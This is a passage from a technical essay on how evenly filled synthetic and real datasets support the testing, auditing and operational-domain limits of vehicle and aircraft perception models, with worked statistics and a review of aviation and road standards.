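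Synthetic data eases the trade-off between rare and common cells, because the developer can often add images to the rare ones without removing any from the common ones. The main drawbacks are then the extra rendering and training time and the distorted confidence scores.

The developer can also train the model first on evenly filled synthetic images and then on a smaller set of real recordings. Marcus and colleagues cite earlier work in which this gave significantly better results on real data than training on both at once. The second stage brings the model's scores closer to real frequencies, but real recordings contain few rare cells, so the model may lose some of what it learned about them. Keeping some synthetic images of those cells in the second stage should reduce that risk, and the developer can test the model on each cell before and after that stage to see whether accuracy has dropped.

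## Why even coverage helps people understand and audit a model

Even coverage helps an auditor find out where a perception model fails and why. In a test set, it lets the auditor measure every cell about equally well and compare the results. In a training set, it rules out one common explanation for a bad result, that the model had too few examples.

### Precision in every cell

Suppose the vehicle detector's test set has 12,000 images, each showing one vehicle. The auditor wants the miss rate (the share of vehicles the detector fails to find) in each of the 24 cells of orientation and light. For a miss rate m measured on n independent images, the 95% margin of error is roughly

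1.96 × √(m(1 − m) / n).

If the test images follow the operating frequencies, a cell that makes up 0.5% of real sightings gets 60 images. A measured miss rate of 10% then has a margin of ±7.6 percentage points, so the true rate could be between about 2% and 18%. An evenly filled test set has 500 images in every cell, which reduces the margin for the same miss rate to ±2.6 points.

| Share of real sightings | Representative test set | Even test set |
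|---|---|---|
| 40% (rear view by day) | 4,800 images, ±0.8 points | 500 images, ±2.6 points |
| 0.5% | 60 images, ±7.6 points | 500 images, ±2.6 points |
| 0.05% (right-facing at dawn or dusk) | 6 images, too few for an estimate | 500 images, ±2.6 points |

Even coverage makes the estimate for the common cell less precise, but this loss is smaller than the gain in precision when an auditor compares common and rare cells. The difference between the first two rows has a margin of ±7.6 points with the representative set, nearly all of it from the 60 images, and ±3.7 points with the even set.

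A perfect score is also stronger evidence when it comes from more images. If the detector finds every car in 60 images, its true miss rate could still be almost 5%. If it finds every car in 500 images, its true miss rate is unlikely to be above 0.6%.

In uneven test sets, the best and worst scores also often come from the smallest cells, where chance has the most influence. The cells in an even set are the same size, but one can still look worst by chance, so the auditor should test the apparently worst cells again on new images.

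All these margins assume independent images, which neighbouring video frames are not.

### Separating variables that occur together

Snow usually comes with a grey sky. Suppose a test set contains only two kinds of weather, and a detector misses 5% of cars under a clear sky with no snow and 18% under a grey sky with snow on the ground. Snow and grey sky are then confounded, so more images of the same two kinds wouldn't show how much of the 13-point difference comes from each.

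A balanced design includes the other two combinations as well, in equal numbers. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| | No snow | Snow on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Clear sky | 5% | 15% |
| Grey sky | 8% | 18% |

Snow adds 10 points under either sky, and a grey sky adds 3 points with or without snow. If the figure for snow under a grey sky were 30%, snow would add 10 points under a clear sky and 22 under a grey one. That would be an interaction, which the auditor can detect only with all four combinations. The design also uses images efficiently. With 500 images per combination, all 2,000 contribute to both the comparison of snow with no snow and the comparison of skies.

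In most recordings the two variables are correlated but not identical. The auditor can then estimate separate effects, but less precisely. If the effects simply add up, a correlation of ρ between snow and grey sky multiplies the variance of each estimated effect by

1 / (1 − ρ²).

The same factor shows how many times more images the auditor needs to get back to the original precision. The table assumes 1,000 images, half of them with snow and half with a grey sky:

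| Correlation ρ | Images with snow and clear sky, or grey sky and no snow | Variance multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 250 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 5 | 50 |
| 1 | 0 | no estimate possible |

When ρ is 0.9, the 50 unusual images provide most of the information that separates the two effects. With more than two variables, the share of one variable's variation that the others together predict replaces ρ², so several modest correlations can add up to a serious problem.

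A full, evenly filled grid has no correlation between any two variables. Excluding cells can make some variables dependent again. In LARD 2.0, for example, the aircraft banks by more than 15° only when it is over 4.5 km from the runway, where the runway looks small. If a detector did badly on steeply banked images, the cause could be the bank or the small runway. An auditor can check this by comparing those images with images of level approaches from the same distance.

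Audits of real recordings often can't isolate the cause of a weakness because several conditions change at once. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) reports the groups of people on which three models did worst. Occlusion, skin colour and clothing colour recurred for the two models tested on BDD100K, which has many night scenes, and Cityscapes, which has rather grey ones. For the third model, tested on brighter railway images, the main weakness was related to age. Clothing colour may matter mostly in poor light, but these audits can't confirm that because the models differed as well as the images. A simulator could help test it by showing the same person in the same clothes at noon and at night.

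Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023), in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, offer a partial remedy for existing data. They had 24,424 sightings of pedestrians from the CARLA simulator, and their model recognised some of the simulator's pedestrian figures less well than others. A figure might have scored badly only because it stood further away or behind more cars. So they paired each sighting of one figure with the most similar sighting of another, based on distance, visibility, size and position in the image, and compared the model's scores within the pairs. The figure was the likely cause in only some cases. In the others, rendering more images of that figure would probably not have helped.

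Matching works only for recorded variables, and it discards sightings that have no close match. If snow never appears under a clear sky, clear-sky sightings have no snowy counterparts to match.

A renderer can also make comparisons more precise by producing exact pairs, in which the same scene appears under two conditions. Suppose a detector misses 50 cars in 500 daytime scenes (10%) and 70 cars in 500 dusk scenes (14%). If the two sets of scenes are unrelated, the difference is 4 points with a margin of error of ±4.0, so it could be due to chance. Now suppose both sets show the same 500 scenes, and 40 of the cars are missed in both versions, 10 only by day and 30 only at dusk. The margin shrinks to ±2.5 points, because cars that are hard to see in any light no longer add noise to the comparison.

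### One test set for several operating profiles

An operating profile is the list of operating frequencies for one particular use. Per-cell results let an auditor calculate the expected miss rate for any profile, by reweighting them with the formula R = Σ p(o) · R(o). Suppose the detector misses 4% of cars by day, 10% at dawn or dusk and 16% at night:

| Use | Day | Dawn or dusk | Night | Expected miss rate |
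|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commuter shuttle | 70% | 20% | 10% | 6.4% |
| Night delivery van | 5% | 15% | 80% | 14.5% |
| Vehicle with a daylight-only ODD | 100% | 0% | 0% | 4.0% |

The plain average over an even test set would be 10%, which is wrong for all three uses. Reweighting the results from that test set gives the right answer for each use, with no need to run the detector again when the profile changes.

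An auditor can also reweight a representative test set, but the small number of images in its rare cells limits how useful this is. A set of 12,000 images that matches the shuttle's profile has 1,200 night images, which would have to make up 80% of the total weight for the delivery van. An even set of the same size has 4,000 night images.

Reweighting has a price. Some cells count for far more than others in the average, but each has the same number of images, so many images add very little. If the variance is similar in every cell, N images spread evenly over M cells are worth only

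N / (M × Σ p(o)²)

representative images for estimating that average. Suppose rear and front views by day make up 40% and 35% of sightings. Their squares alone sum to 0.28, and the other 22 cells might bring the total to 0.3. The 12,000 images are then worth 12,000 / (24 × 0.3), or about 1,670. At a miss rate of 10%, the margin on the overall average is ±1.4 points instead of ±0.5. The loss is smaller if the common cells are also the easy ones, because results vary less where misses are rare.

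The auditor has to get the operating frequencies from another source, such as weather records, traffic counts or the vehicles' logs. Reweighting also corrects only the balance between cells, not the mix of images within each cell. If half the test images in the night cell show empty country roads, and the delivery van drives only in cities, the 16% may be wrong for the van.

The auditor can reweight miss rates and false alarms per image by averaging the per-cell scores, because both are simple averages. Average precision depends on a ranking of the detections from all images together by confidence, so the auditor has to recompute it with a weight on each image.

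### What even training data adds

Suppose the detector misses 5% of rear views by day and 20% of right-facing cars at dusk. If it was trained on 2,400 representative images, about 960 were of the first kind and one was of the second. The shortage of dusk examples is then the obvious explanation, and the auditor can't easily tell whether there are other causes. If it was trained on 100 images of each kind, the number of examples can't explain the difference. The auditor can then check whether side views at dusk are harder to see, whether their labels are poor, or whether the renderer draws them badly.

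When a model is trained on ordinary recordings, the cause of a weakness found in an audit can be hard to identify. *Synscapes* (Wrenninge and Unger, 2018) used synthetic street scenes to test a segmentation model, which assigns a class to every pixel. The model had been trained on Cityscapes, and its scores for trucks, buses and trains depended on whether the vehicle was oncoming or heading the same way as the camera. Wrenninge and Unger suggest that the training data may have contained more of one view, or that a truck may simply be easier to tell from a bus when seen from behind. Varying the views evenly in the test images couldn't distinguish between these explanations, but training a second model on equal numbers of both views could have.

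Balanced training data can also stop a model from learning a coincidence. Hagn tested a segmentation model on a synthetic pedestrian standing in the road. The model recognised the person and most of the road, but labelled the patch of road under the person's feet as pavement. Hagn suspects the cause is the training data, in which the pedestrians stood on the pavement and not on the road. Person and pavement were confounded, so training did not penalise the model for linking them.

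Some cells will still be harder to learn than others. If doubling the training images for a weak cell leaves its miss rate at 20%, more of the same images probably won't help.

### Audits of street-scene models

Wrenninge and Unger designed Synscapes partly for audits. It has 25,000 images, each of a different computer-generated street. Wrenninge and Unger varied the scene settings independently, so an auditor who selects only the images with a low sun still has an even spread of traffic, road widths and other settings.

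They ran a detector trained on KITTI on 20,000 of the images. It found pedestrians about equally well from all four sides, but its performance dropped sharply at around 50 m. A person at 10 m who was 80% hidden was as hard to detect as a fully visible person more than 50 m away. The detector found cars most reliably when they faced the camera, but beyond 80 m it did slightly better on side views, perhaps because a car looks larger from the side.

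The Cityscapes segmentation model showed the opposite pattern, doing worse on cars seen from the front or back. It also did best on partly hidden cars, while the KITTI detector did best on fully visible ones. Wrenninge and Unger attribute this difference to the training data, since Cityscapes has crowded streets and KITTI has many more cars standing alone. Both models were tested on the same synthetic street scenes, so the test images alone can't explain the contrast, although the models also had different tasks.

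To look at many settings at once, they divided the segmentation results into 64 groups and fitted a straight line relating each setting to each class's score. The vehicle's speed, which causes motion blur, and the height of the sun had the strongest effects. They kept every relationship with a p-value of 0.05 or less. About one in 20 unrelated pairs would pass that test by chance, so the weaker relationships on their chart need confirmation.

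Sampling the scene settings evenly doesn't produce even coverage of everything an auditor might measure. Distance and occlusion depend on where the objects are in the scene. Very few things can stand between the camera and a car less than 5 m away, so Synscapes has few heavily hidden cars at that range, and the low scores for those cars are unreliable. The domain gap also makes the KITTI detector's absolute scores on synthetic images a poor guide to its performance on real roads. Its mean average precision was 0.46 on real KITTI images and 0.21 on Synscapes. The differences between cells are more useful, as long as the renderer is about equally realistic in all of them.

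In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at NIST used a full grid instead. In their simulated test, five detectors look for a stop sign as a car drives towards it at 30 mph (48 km/h). The detectors pass if their average confidence reaches 0.75 before the car is within its stopping distance of 25.55 m. The main grid has three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun direction and sun height, and four degrees of occlusion, which makes 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios. Each fog level appears in 324 of them with the same mix of other conditions, and each combination of fog and sun height appears in 108.

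Fog and a low sun had the largest effects, and the detectors disagreed most when both were present. Occlusion alone could also keep confidence low. When a parked ambulance partly hid the sign in clear weather, average confidence was close to zero at the stopping distance and passed 0.75 only when the car was within 13.55 m.

The design makes these comparisons fair, but the choice of levels limits what they mean. The main grid used sun heights of −10°, 23° and 57°, so its "low sun" means after sunset. It has no scenarios with the sun just above the horizon, shining into the camera. A second set of 1,056 scenarios used more levels and harsher conditions. All of the scenarios used the stopping distance for a dry road. By the team's formula, a car needs about 51 m on wet asphalt, so the rainy scenarios were too easy to pass. Every scenario also used the same approach to the same sign, so the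 grid can't show how much results would vary between streets.

Vassilev and colleagues treat disagreement between the detectors as a warning, but this can fail in the worst conditions. In a real test drive at 25 mph, with a person partly blocking the sign, all five detectors missed it until the car was already inside its stopping distance, so there was no disagreement to reveal the error. The team made only two such drives and describes the match between the drives and the simulation as qualitative.

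They also call the full grid a fundamental limitation, because it already required too many scenarios to add more variables or finer steps. A covering array would have needed far fewer scenarios, but it would not have put equal numbers in every combination, so the comparisons would have been less precise.

### Finding the cause of a failure

After finding a weak cell, the auditor still has to work out the cause. With a simulator, they can quickly test a hypothesis by rendering images designed for that purpose.

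In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) built a tool that places three-dimensional objects in front of different backgrounds and varies the angle, distance and surface texture. They used it to test a common image classifier, which recognised a coffee mug less often when the inside was visible. They suspected that the mugs in its training photographs usually contained coffee, which made it worse at recognising empty ones. To test this, they rendered the mug with various mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The classifier's answer stayed the same for every liquid from only 21% of viewpoints. It was most likely to answer "coffee mug" when the mug contained coffee, and became more likely to answer "bucket", "cup" or "pill bottle" as the team added water or milk. The investigation took one person less than a day.

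Across 408 backgrounds, the classifier recognized the mug best in front of skies, fields and mountains, and worst indoors and in cities, where mugs are usually found. Clutter is a more plausible cause than location, because the outdoor backgrounds were plainer and accuracy was lower on backgrounds with more edges. However, no test separated the two by rendering the mug in a plain kitchen and a cluttered field.

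Some failures appeared only with particular combinations of variables. The classifier was generally very good at recognising an orange at twice the normal size, but failed at that size against one sunlit mountain scene. Separate averages for size and background would have hidden this failure.

Leclerc and colleagues checked whether such results hold outside the simulator. For each of several objects, they picked ten rendered scenes, five that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong, then rebuilt the scenes in a real room and photographed them. The classifier's success or failure on the photograph matched that on the rendered scene in 85% of cases. Since half of the rendered scenes were failures, guessing would have matched about 50% of the time, so this is good evidence that the results hold in real scenes, although it comes from one room and one classifier. Results matched less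 often for metal objects such as a hammer, probably because their reflections are hard to render.

Hagn describes a similar method for street scenes. If a detector misses a child in front of the car at sunset, the program renders the same scene at other times of day. If the detector finds the child at noon, the lighting probably caused the miss. *VALERIE22* (Grau and Hagn, 2023) describes a public dataset from this project that records each pedestrian's distance, occlusion, contrast with the background and number of visible pixels.

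Using these measurements, Hagn found that detectors missed fewer pedestrians as the number of visible pixels grew, and more as occlusion increased. Higher contrast also reduced misses, though less consistently. Horizontal position had no clear effect. The effect of vertical position remained an open question because the camera angle was fixed, the streets were flat, and most of the image's height contained few or no pedestrians. The charts show each variable separately, but the variables change together (a nearer pedestrian is taller, wider and has more pixels), so the charts don't show which matters most.

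Hagn also has a method for finding variables that nobody listed. He trained a small classifier to predict from size, occlusion, contrast and position whether a pedestrian should be detectable, then looked for pedestrians the detector missed despite a prediction that they should be easy to detect. Several were kneeling or sitting, including children, and one wore traditional Arabian clothing. The classifier's inputs didn't include pose or clothing, but both mattered for detectors trained on European street images. This method is a good check on any list of nuisance variables because it uses the model's unexplained errors to identify possible missing variables.

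Re-rendering the same scene is much better for testing than for training. One VALERIE sequence has 10,855 images of only 700 scenes, rendered under different lighting. Hagn found that adding the sequence to the training data made the model worse on real images, and recommends using only a sample of it.

### The case for testing by operating frequency

Software engineers have long argued that tests should reflect how people use a program, so that testing finds the failures users will meet most often. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that uniform coverage may focus testing effort on the wrong inputs. They point to RELAI, a scheme by Cotroneo and colleagues that samples test inputs from an operational profile.

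Miss counts from an even test set can mislead a team about which problem to fix first. Suppose the detector misses 1% of rear views by day, which make up 40% of sightings, and 20% of right-facing cars at dusk, which make up 0.05%. In 100,000 real sightings, it would miss 400 rear views by day and 10 right-facing cars at dusk. An even test set with 500 images of each would show about 5 and 100 misses. A team that ranked problems by the test counts would start with the dusk failure, which causes one-fortieth as many misses in real use. Representative testing is also better for estimating a single overall miss rate under one known profile, because the 12,000 images, if spread evenly, give only as much precision as 1,670 representative ones.

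But the auditor can correct the order by multiplying each miss rate by its operating frequency, which gives 0.4% and 0.01%. It is harder to estimate the miss rates from a representative test set, which would contain six right-facing cars at dusk and perhaps one miss, too few to tell a miss rate of 20% from one of 40%. The difference matters if a miss in this cell is especially dangerous, or if another customer drives mostly at dusk.

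I expect most safety-critical projects to need both a representative test set, preferably of real recordings, to measure the overall rate, and an even one to find and explain weaknesses. The two sets can also be checked against each other, because the reweighted result from the even set should match the result from the representative set. In the example above, a gap of more than about 1.5 points would be hard to explain by chance. It would mean that the frequencies used for reweighting are wrong, the synthetic images behave differently from real ones, or an important variable is missing.

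### Failures inside well-covered cells

A more troubling objection is that a cell can be full of test images and still contain failures that none of them reveal. Stefani and colleagues explain this with Voas's propagation-infection-execution model from software testing. In that model, a test exposes a fault only if the program runs the faulty part, the fault corrupts the program's internal state, and the corruption reaches the output. Filling a cell with test images guarantees at most that the faulty part runs.

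Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, looked for such failures in image classifiers. They rendered about half a million images of everyday objects, drawing the camera and light settings evenly from fixed ranges, and tested the classifiers on new images made the same way. A standard network, ResNet18, classified 75% of the new images correctly. Its errors showed no clear pattern by camera position, direction, rotation or field of view. Unlike people, who find upside-down objects and odd viewpoints harder, the networks had no such weak regions.

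The team then started from images that the network had classified correctly and searched for a nearby camera or light setting that would make it fail, without leaving the training ranges:

| Model | Failure found by moving the camera | Failure found by changing the light |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 71% of images | 42% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 58% | 36% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 85% | 65% |

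For the first network, the average change was 1.8% of the camera's range and 6.5% of the light's. A 45° orientation sector is 12.5% of a full circle, so changes this small would usually stay inside one cell. Smaller cells wouldn't help much, because the failures follow no pattern that a finer grid would reveal.

More data may reduce the problem, but the amount needed may be impractical. In a simpler experiment with points instead of images, Madan and colleagues found that going from 20 dimensions to 100 raised the amount of training data needed for robustness almost a hundredfold. With 500 dimensions, 10 million points weren't enough. Adding 20,000 of the discovered failures to 100,000 training points made no difference. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) reports better results on an artificial image task with 66 million training samples. Most of the remaining errors were close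 to the true boundary between two classes, where the right answer is hard to see. Attacks restricted to realistic images were over 90% less effective. That task was much simpler than a street scene, though, and the paper also finds that the goal gets harder to reach as the number of dimensions grows.

These results don't make per-cell miss rates wrong, because a search isn't a random sample. Suppose a detector fails on 1% of the views close to a given image, and a search tries 200 of them. If the failures are independent, the search has an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of finding at least one, so the detector could look fragile even though its miss rate is 1%. The miss rate better predicts how often the detector will fail in that cell, and comparisons between cells remain valid.

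An auditor can't claim that a cell is safe because its test images passed. From 500 images, the auditor can reasonably conclude that the detector misses about 2% of right-facing cars at dusk, but not that it works for such cars in general, and may not be able to say which 2% it will miss. How much this matters depends on the rest of the system. The detector in a moving car receives views of another vehicle from many slightly different positions, so an isolated miss may last only a frame or two. If both vehicles are standing still, the same miss could last until one of them moves.

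An auditor could also measure this by taking 50 images from each cell that the detector handled correctly, making small changes to the camera and light within the cell's limits, and recording how often a fixed number of tries produces a miss. Two cells with the same miss rate might differ greatly on this measure, and the more fragile one would be the better place to look for failures that last.

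## How dataset coverage and the operational design domain constrain each other

The operational design domain (ODD) determines which cells the dataset must fill, and the per-cell results show which parts of the ODD the system can support. When an audit reveals a weak cell, the developer has to decide whether the system should operate in those conditions. The developer can add data or change the design to keep them in the ODD, or narrow the ODD to exclude them.

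Cappi and colleagues had to revise the ODD of their landing aid because of limits in both the model and the image generator. They required the aircraft to be in the approach cone of only one runway because an ordinary object detector can't tell which of two parallel runways the pilot wants. They restricted the ODD to clear daylight because of the limits of Google Earth Studio, but they call that restriction obsolete now that their generator also uses Microsoft Flight Simulator. The simulator makes night testing possible, but someone still has to produce the images and measure the results before pilots can rely on the aid after dark.

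### A detector that fails at night in side view

As an invented example, suppose the vehicle detector may miss at most 5% of vehicles in any of its 24 cells of orientation and light. With 500 test images per cell, it misses 3% or fewer in 22 cells, but 18% in each of the other two, which contain left-facing and right-facing vehicles at night. The margin of error on the 18% is ±3.4 percentage points, so chance can't explain the failure. A physical cause is plausible, because at night a vehicle's lamps are visible from the front or rear, but from the side it is mostly a dark shape.

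The developer might start by adding training images. If the miss rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of images, reducing it from 18% to 5% takes about 13 times as many, or 1,300 per cell instead of 100. That is 2,400 extra images for the two cells. The first doubling should reduce the miss rate to about 13%. If it stays near 18%, the camera may not be recording enough of the car.

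Filling gaps with synthetic scenes is an established practice. *Scenario Coverage* (Bonny, Yildiz and Roy-Singh, 2026), an account of ODD validation at the self-driving company Nuro, shows a synthetic scene generated from a plain-language description to fill a coverage gap. This is the company's own example, and one scene can't show whether filling gaps made its vehicles safer. A developer should measure any generated scene before counting it towards a cell.

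EASA warns that correcting or enlarging the data after a failed test may invalidate the test set. The developer has used the test results to decide what to train on, so the same images no longer give an independent measurement. Replacing the whole test set takes another 12,000 images, which cost much less to produce in a simulator than to collect on the road. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) suggests keeping a test set that the developers never see, but notes that repeated testing against it still leaks information.

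Where more data can't help, a design change such as a more sensitive camera might. But the new camera's images will differ from the old ones, and a change of bit depth alone lowered the scores of the car detectors described earlier. The developer would have to show that the old images are still suitable or fill all 24 cells again.

Another option is to use lidar for detection at night. Kaakai and colleagues describe an ODD as the portion of the operating conditions that designers allocate to one layer of a system. The camera detector could therefore have an ODD of day, dawn and dusk, while the vehicle still drives at night. The lidar detector then needs its own dataset, with its own nuisance variables, such as spray that scatters the laser.

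The developer could also limit the speed. Suppose nearly all the missed cars are more than 30 m away. With a delay of half a second and braking at 6 m/s², a vehicle can stop within 30 m from a speed v (in metres per second) if

0.5v + v²/12 ≤ 30,

which gives about 16 m/s, or 58 km/h. On a wet road with braking at 3 m/s², the limit is 12 m/s, or 43 km/h. The ODD now contains a dependency between speed, light and road surface. The dataset also needs distance as a variable, because the argument depends on the detector working within 30 m. Splitting each cell at 30 m would raise the total from 24 to 48.

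Narrowing the ODD is the quickest response. If the developer excludes night, only 16 cells remain, and the unchanged detector passes in all of them. The vehicle can then no longer operate after dark, and it needs a reliable way to detect darkness.

### Limits that the vehicle can check

The vehicle couldn't obey a limit that excluded only the two failing cells and kept the rest of the night. It has no control over which way other cars face, and it would have to detect a car before it could work out that the car was side-on, so the cars it missed would not trigger the limit when they should.

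An ODD limit is therefore weak if the system can't measure the variable in operation without relying on the component that the limit protects. According to Cappi and colleagues, ISO 34503 makes the system's designers responsible for ensuring that it operates only within its ODD and is deactivated elsewhere. They can't ensure this if nothing can check whether the system is within the limit.

The developer can sometimes substitute a variable that the vehicle can determine. Side views are common at junctions, so the vehicle could use its map to restrict night driving to motorways. This removes most side views but leaves a rare and dangerous one, a crashed car across the lane.

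Excluding night altogether is easier to enforce. The vehicle can calculate the sun's elevation from its clock and position. At a latitude of 50° around the equinox, the sun sinks by about 9.6° per hour after sunset, so it takes about 19 minutes to go from −3° to −6°. The vehicle can predict the descent and reject a journey that would finish too late.

Sun elevation doesn't account for storms or tunnels, so the vehicle also needs a light sensor. Suppose the test results support driving down to 10 lux, and the sensor can read up to 30% too high. A reading of 13 lux could then mean a true value of 10, so the vehicle has to start handing over control at 13. An oncoming car's headlamps could push the reading above 13 at night, so the vehicle should drive itself only if the sun's elevation and the light reading are both acceptable.

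The time a handover takes also matters. On an ordinary evening, the light hardly changes during a ten-second handover, but a vehicle entering a dark tunnel at 90 km/h would travel 250 m before the handover was complete. Therefore, either the map has to exclude tunnels in advance or the dataset has to include them.

Some published ODD limits are precise but harder to apply on the road. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) sets combined thresholds on fog, sun angle, vehicle lighting and speed, so for some combinations of the other conditions, whether the vehicle is within its ODD depends on its speed. The paper defines heavy rain as at least 0.77 cm per hour. At that rate, only 0.13 mm falls in a minute, which is hard to measure from a moving car. A windscreen sensor can estimate the rate from the drops on the glass, but the developer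 would have to measure the sensor's error and add a margin, as with the light sensor.

A developer who excludes night from the operational design domain (ODD) still needs night images. Some are for testing the handover, which may begin inside the ODD and finish outside it, and others are for testing the check that conditions are within the ODD. EASA asks for robustness tests that include out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the data the model was developed on.

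### The target operational domain

ISO 34503 distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, which Cappi and colleagues describe as the real-world conditions that a system may encounter. (EASA instead uses "operational domain" to mean the conditions for which designers intend the whole system.) Nobody can specify the target operational domain completely, and it is normally larger than the ODD. Designers are supposed to bring the ODD as close to it as they can.

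The difference matters when a developer reports coverage. Narrowing the ODD can raise the share of required cells in which the detector passes, while reducing how often anybody can use it. The table takes the detector above and the two operating profiles from the previous section:

| ODD | Cells that pass | Shuttle's sightings inside the ODD | Delivery van's sightings inside the ODD |
|---|---|---|---|
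| All hours | 22 of 24 | 100% | 100% |
| Night excluded | 16 of 16 | 90% | 20% |
| Day only | 8 of 8 | 70% | 5% |

Excluding night is a reasonable compromise for the shuttle. For the van, it produces a perfect result but leaves the system switched off most of the time, so the van's owner has good reason to pay for more data or a lidar. Developers should report the last two columns next to any coverage score.

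Narrowing the ODD also doesn't narrow the target operational domain. A daytime-only shuttle that gets stuck in traffic at dusk will still be on the road after dark. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, a 2025 proposal for applying EASA's guidance, calls for some operational scenarios in which the system is outside its intended conditions, to show what it falls back on.

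### What aviation guidance asks of the data

EASA's concept paper includes the feedback loop in objective DM-08, which requires applicants to confirm that both the datasets and the ODD are appropriate, and to reassess the ODD as part of this. The test set has to cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". EASA doesn't specify that level, and expects applicants to assess completeness case by case, using several methods and a lot of expert judgement.

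Stefani and colleagues point out this gap and describe the closest thing to an official worked example, the ForMuLA report by EASA and Collins Aerospace. That report also proposes counting examples in subspaces of the ODD, but its case study does this for only two variables, mission pattern and operating environment, and relies on visual inspection of the result. The report doesn't specify how fine the subspaces should be.

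Objective LM-16 is more specific but still open to interpretation. It calls for an evaluation of the trained model "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters". On a lenient reading, the 40-image covering array described earlier would be enough for the vehicle detector with five weather types. If the applicant needs 500 images of each pair to estimate a miss rate, the total is at least 20,000, since each image can show only one of the 40 combinations of orientation and weather. An applicant would be wise to agree on the reading with EASA before collecting images.

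A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International has been working since 2019 on a more detailed standard for aviation, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. Committee slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) set a publication target of June 2026, but EUROCAE's annual report published that month (EUROCAE, 2026) still listed the standard as under development. The working group's EUROCAE page now gives a target of 31 December 2026.

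In 2024, Cappi and colleagues described the standard's planned contents, which will require developers to trace the link between the ODD and the data in both directions. Tracing from the ODD to the data reveals conditions with no images, and tracing back reveals images outside the ODD. They quote the standard's definition of completeness as the extent to which a dataset covers the ODD "according to the specified criteria", so developers still have to specify the criteria, including how many images are enough.

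### What road and EU rules ask

ISO 21448 covers road-vehicle hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as when a detector works as built but misses a dark car. Abrecht and colleagues explain the standard's chain of causes. In the example above, the night-time side view is a triggering condition that activates a weakness in the network. The network then fails to report the car, and the vehicle may not brake.

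Clause 11 of the standard requires developers to show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. Clause 13 requires them to monitor vehicles in use, to check their estimate of that risk and to find new risks as conditions change. These clauses set a target for risk, not coverage. Developers could fill every cell of a dataset and still fail clause 11 if the detector performs badly in those cells, and field monitoring can reveal conditions that nobody included in the ODD. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for AI in road vehicles, including how to specify and maintain datasets.

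International rules for approving automated vehicles also refer to the ODD. The law firm Sidley reports that a draft UN global technical regulation requires manufacturers to describe the ODD, including weather and lighting. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) reports that the safety assessment framework proposed for such approvals requires test scenarios that "adequately" cover the ODD. This requirement also has no numerical threshold.

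UN News (2026) reported in June that a UN forum had adopted rules under which automated driving must at least match a competent human driver. Manufacturers have to provide evidence from simulation, track tests and real-world trials. One of the legal instruments, a draft UN Regulation, isn't final yet. Under the United Nations (2026) notification dated 30 July, the treaty's members have six months to object, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do.

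Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete for the intended purpose. It doesn't apply directly to most cars and aircraft, which have their own safety laws. Instead, the Act amends those laws so that future rules made under them take its requirements into account. Article 108 does this for aviation, and Articles 107 and 109 make similar changes to the law on approving road vehicles. EASA's 2025 proposal was the first step for aviation, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second, planned for 2026, would bring the general framework into the rules for each area of aviation.

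### Does the network have the same domain?

These texts all start from a domain that people describe in words and numbers. *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (Ryan and McDermid, 2024), a short position paper, argues that such a domain is the wrong foundation for testing a neural network.

In ordinary engineering, a manufacturer can design a part for a certain temperature range, and a simple sensor can detect when the temperature leaves it. A human operator also understands the surroundings much as the designers do, and so can notice when conditions become unsuitable. Neither safeguard works for a neural network, which processes arrays of numbers rather than concepts such as "dusk" or "side view". The boundaries of the conditions in which it works reliably may not match any human category.

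If so, a tighter ODD, more unusual test cases and more training data don't solve the underlying problem. Ryan and McDermid accept that these measures may close a few more gaps, but the effort could be out of proportion to the benefit. Worse, a team that has filled every cell may believe that it has tested every kind of situation, when it has only tested the kinds that people have names for.

Abrecht and colleagues give further reasons to take this objection seriously. They distinguish the distribution of conditions in the ODD from the distribution of the sensor data, and consider it practically impossible to list every property of the world that affects the sensor data. Two networks can score equally on the same data yet have quite different hidden weaknesses. Abrecht and colleagues would use the ODD to plan data collection and rely on varied real recordings to capture the small details nobody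 specified. Synthetic data are less suited to capturing such details, because a renderer includes only what somebody built into it. The failures that Madan and colleagues found inside well-covered ranges are also good evidence for the objection.

Ryan and McDermid's own examples are less convincing. One, a piece of street art that a detector labelled as a bus, fits their argument well. The other is a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated car killed a woman pushing a bicycle after it kept changing its classification of her and lost track of her path. But "pedestrian pushing a bicycle" is an ordinary human description, so a designer could have put it on a list of required conditions, and testing it might have revealed the fault.

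In one proposal, developers would still use a human-defined domain to design the system, then examine the trained network to find the domain in which it actually works. Engineers would try to manage each gap between the two domains elsewhere in the system, and retrain only if the gap was serious and they had no better remedy. In operation, a monitor would check for conditions beyond the network's own limits, without assuming that rain or fog impairs the network because it impairs people.

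Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible this is. Someone would have to translate the network's internal representation into terms that a safety engineer can use. Retraining could also move the network's limits, which would require an updated safety analysis. Human-defined cells stay the same after retraining, so a developer can compare the old and new miss rates for right-facing cars at night. Developers can also use these cells to write instructions that drivers and pilots can follow, such as "Do not use after sunset", whereas no one could follow a boundary in a space of several hundred neuron activations.

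### Using both kinds of coverage

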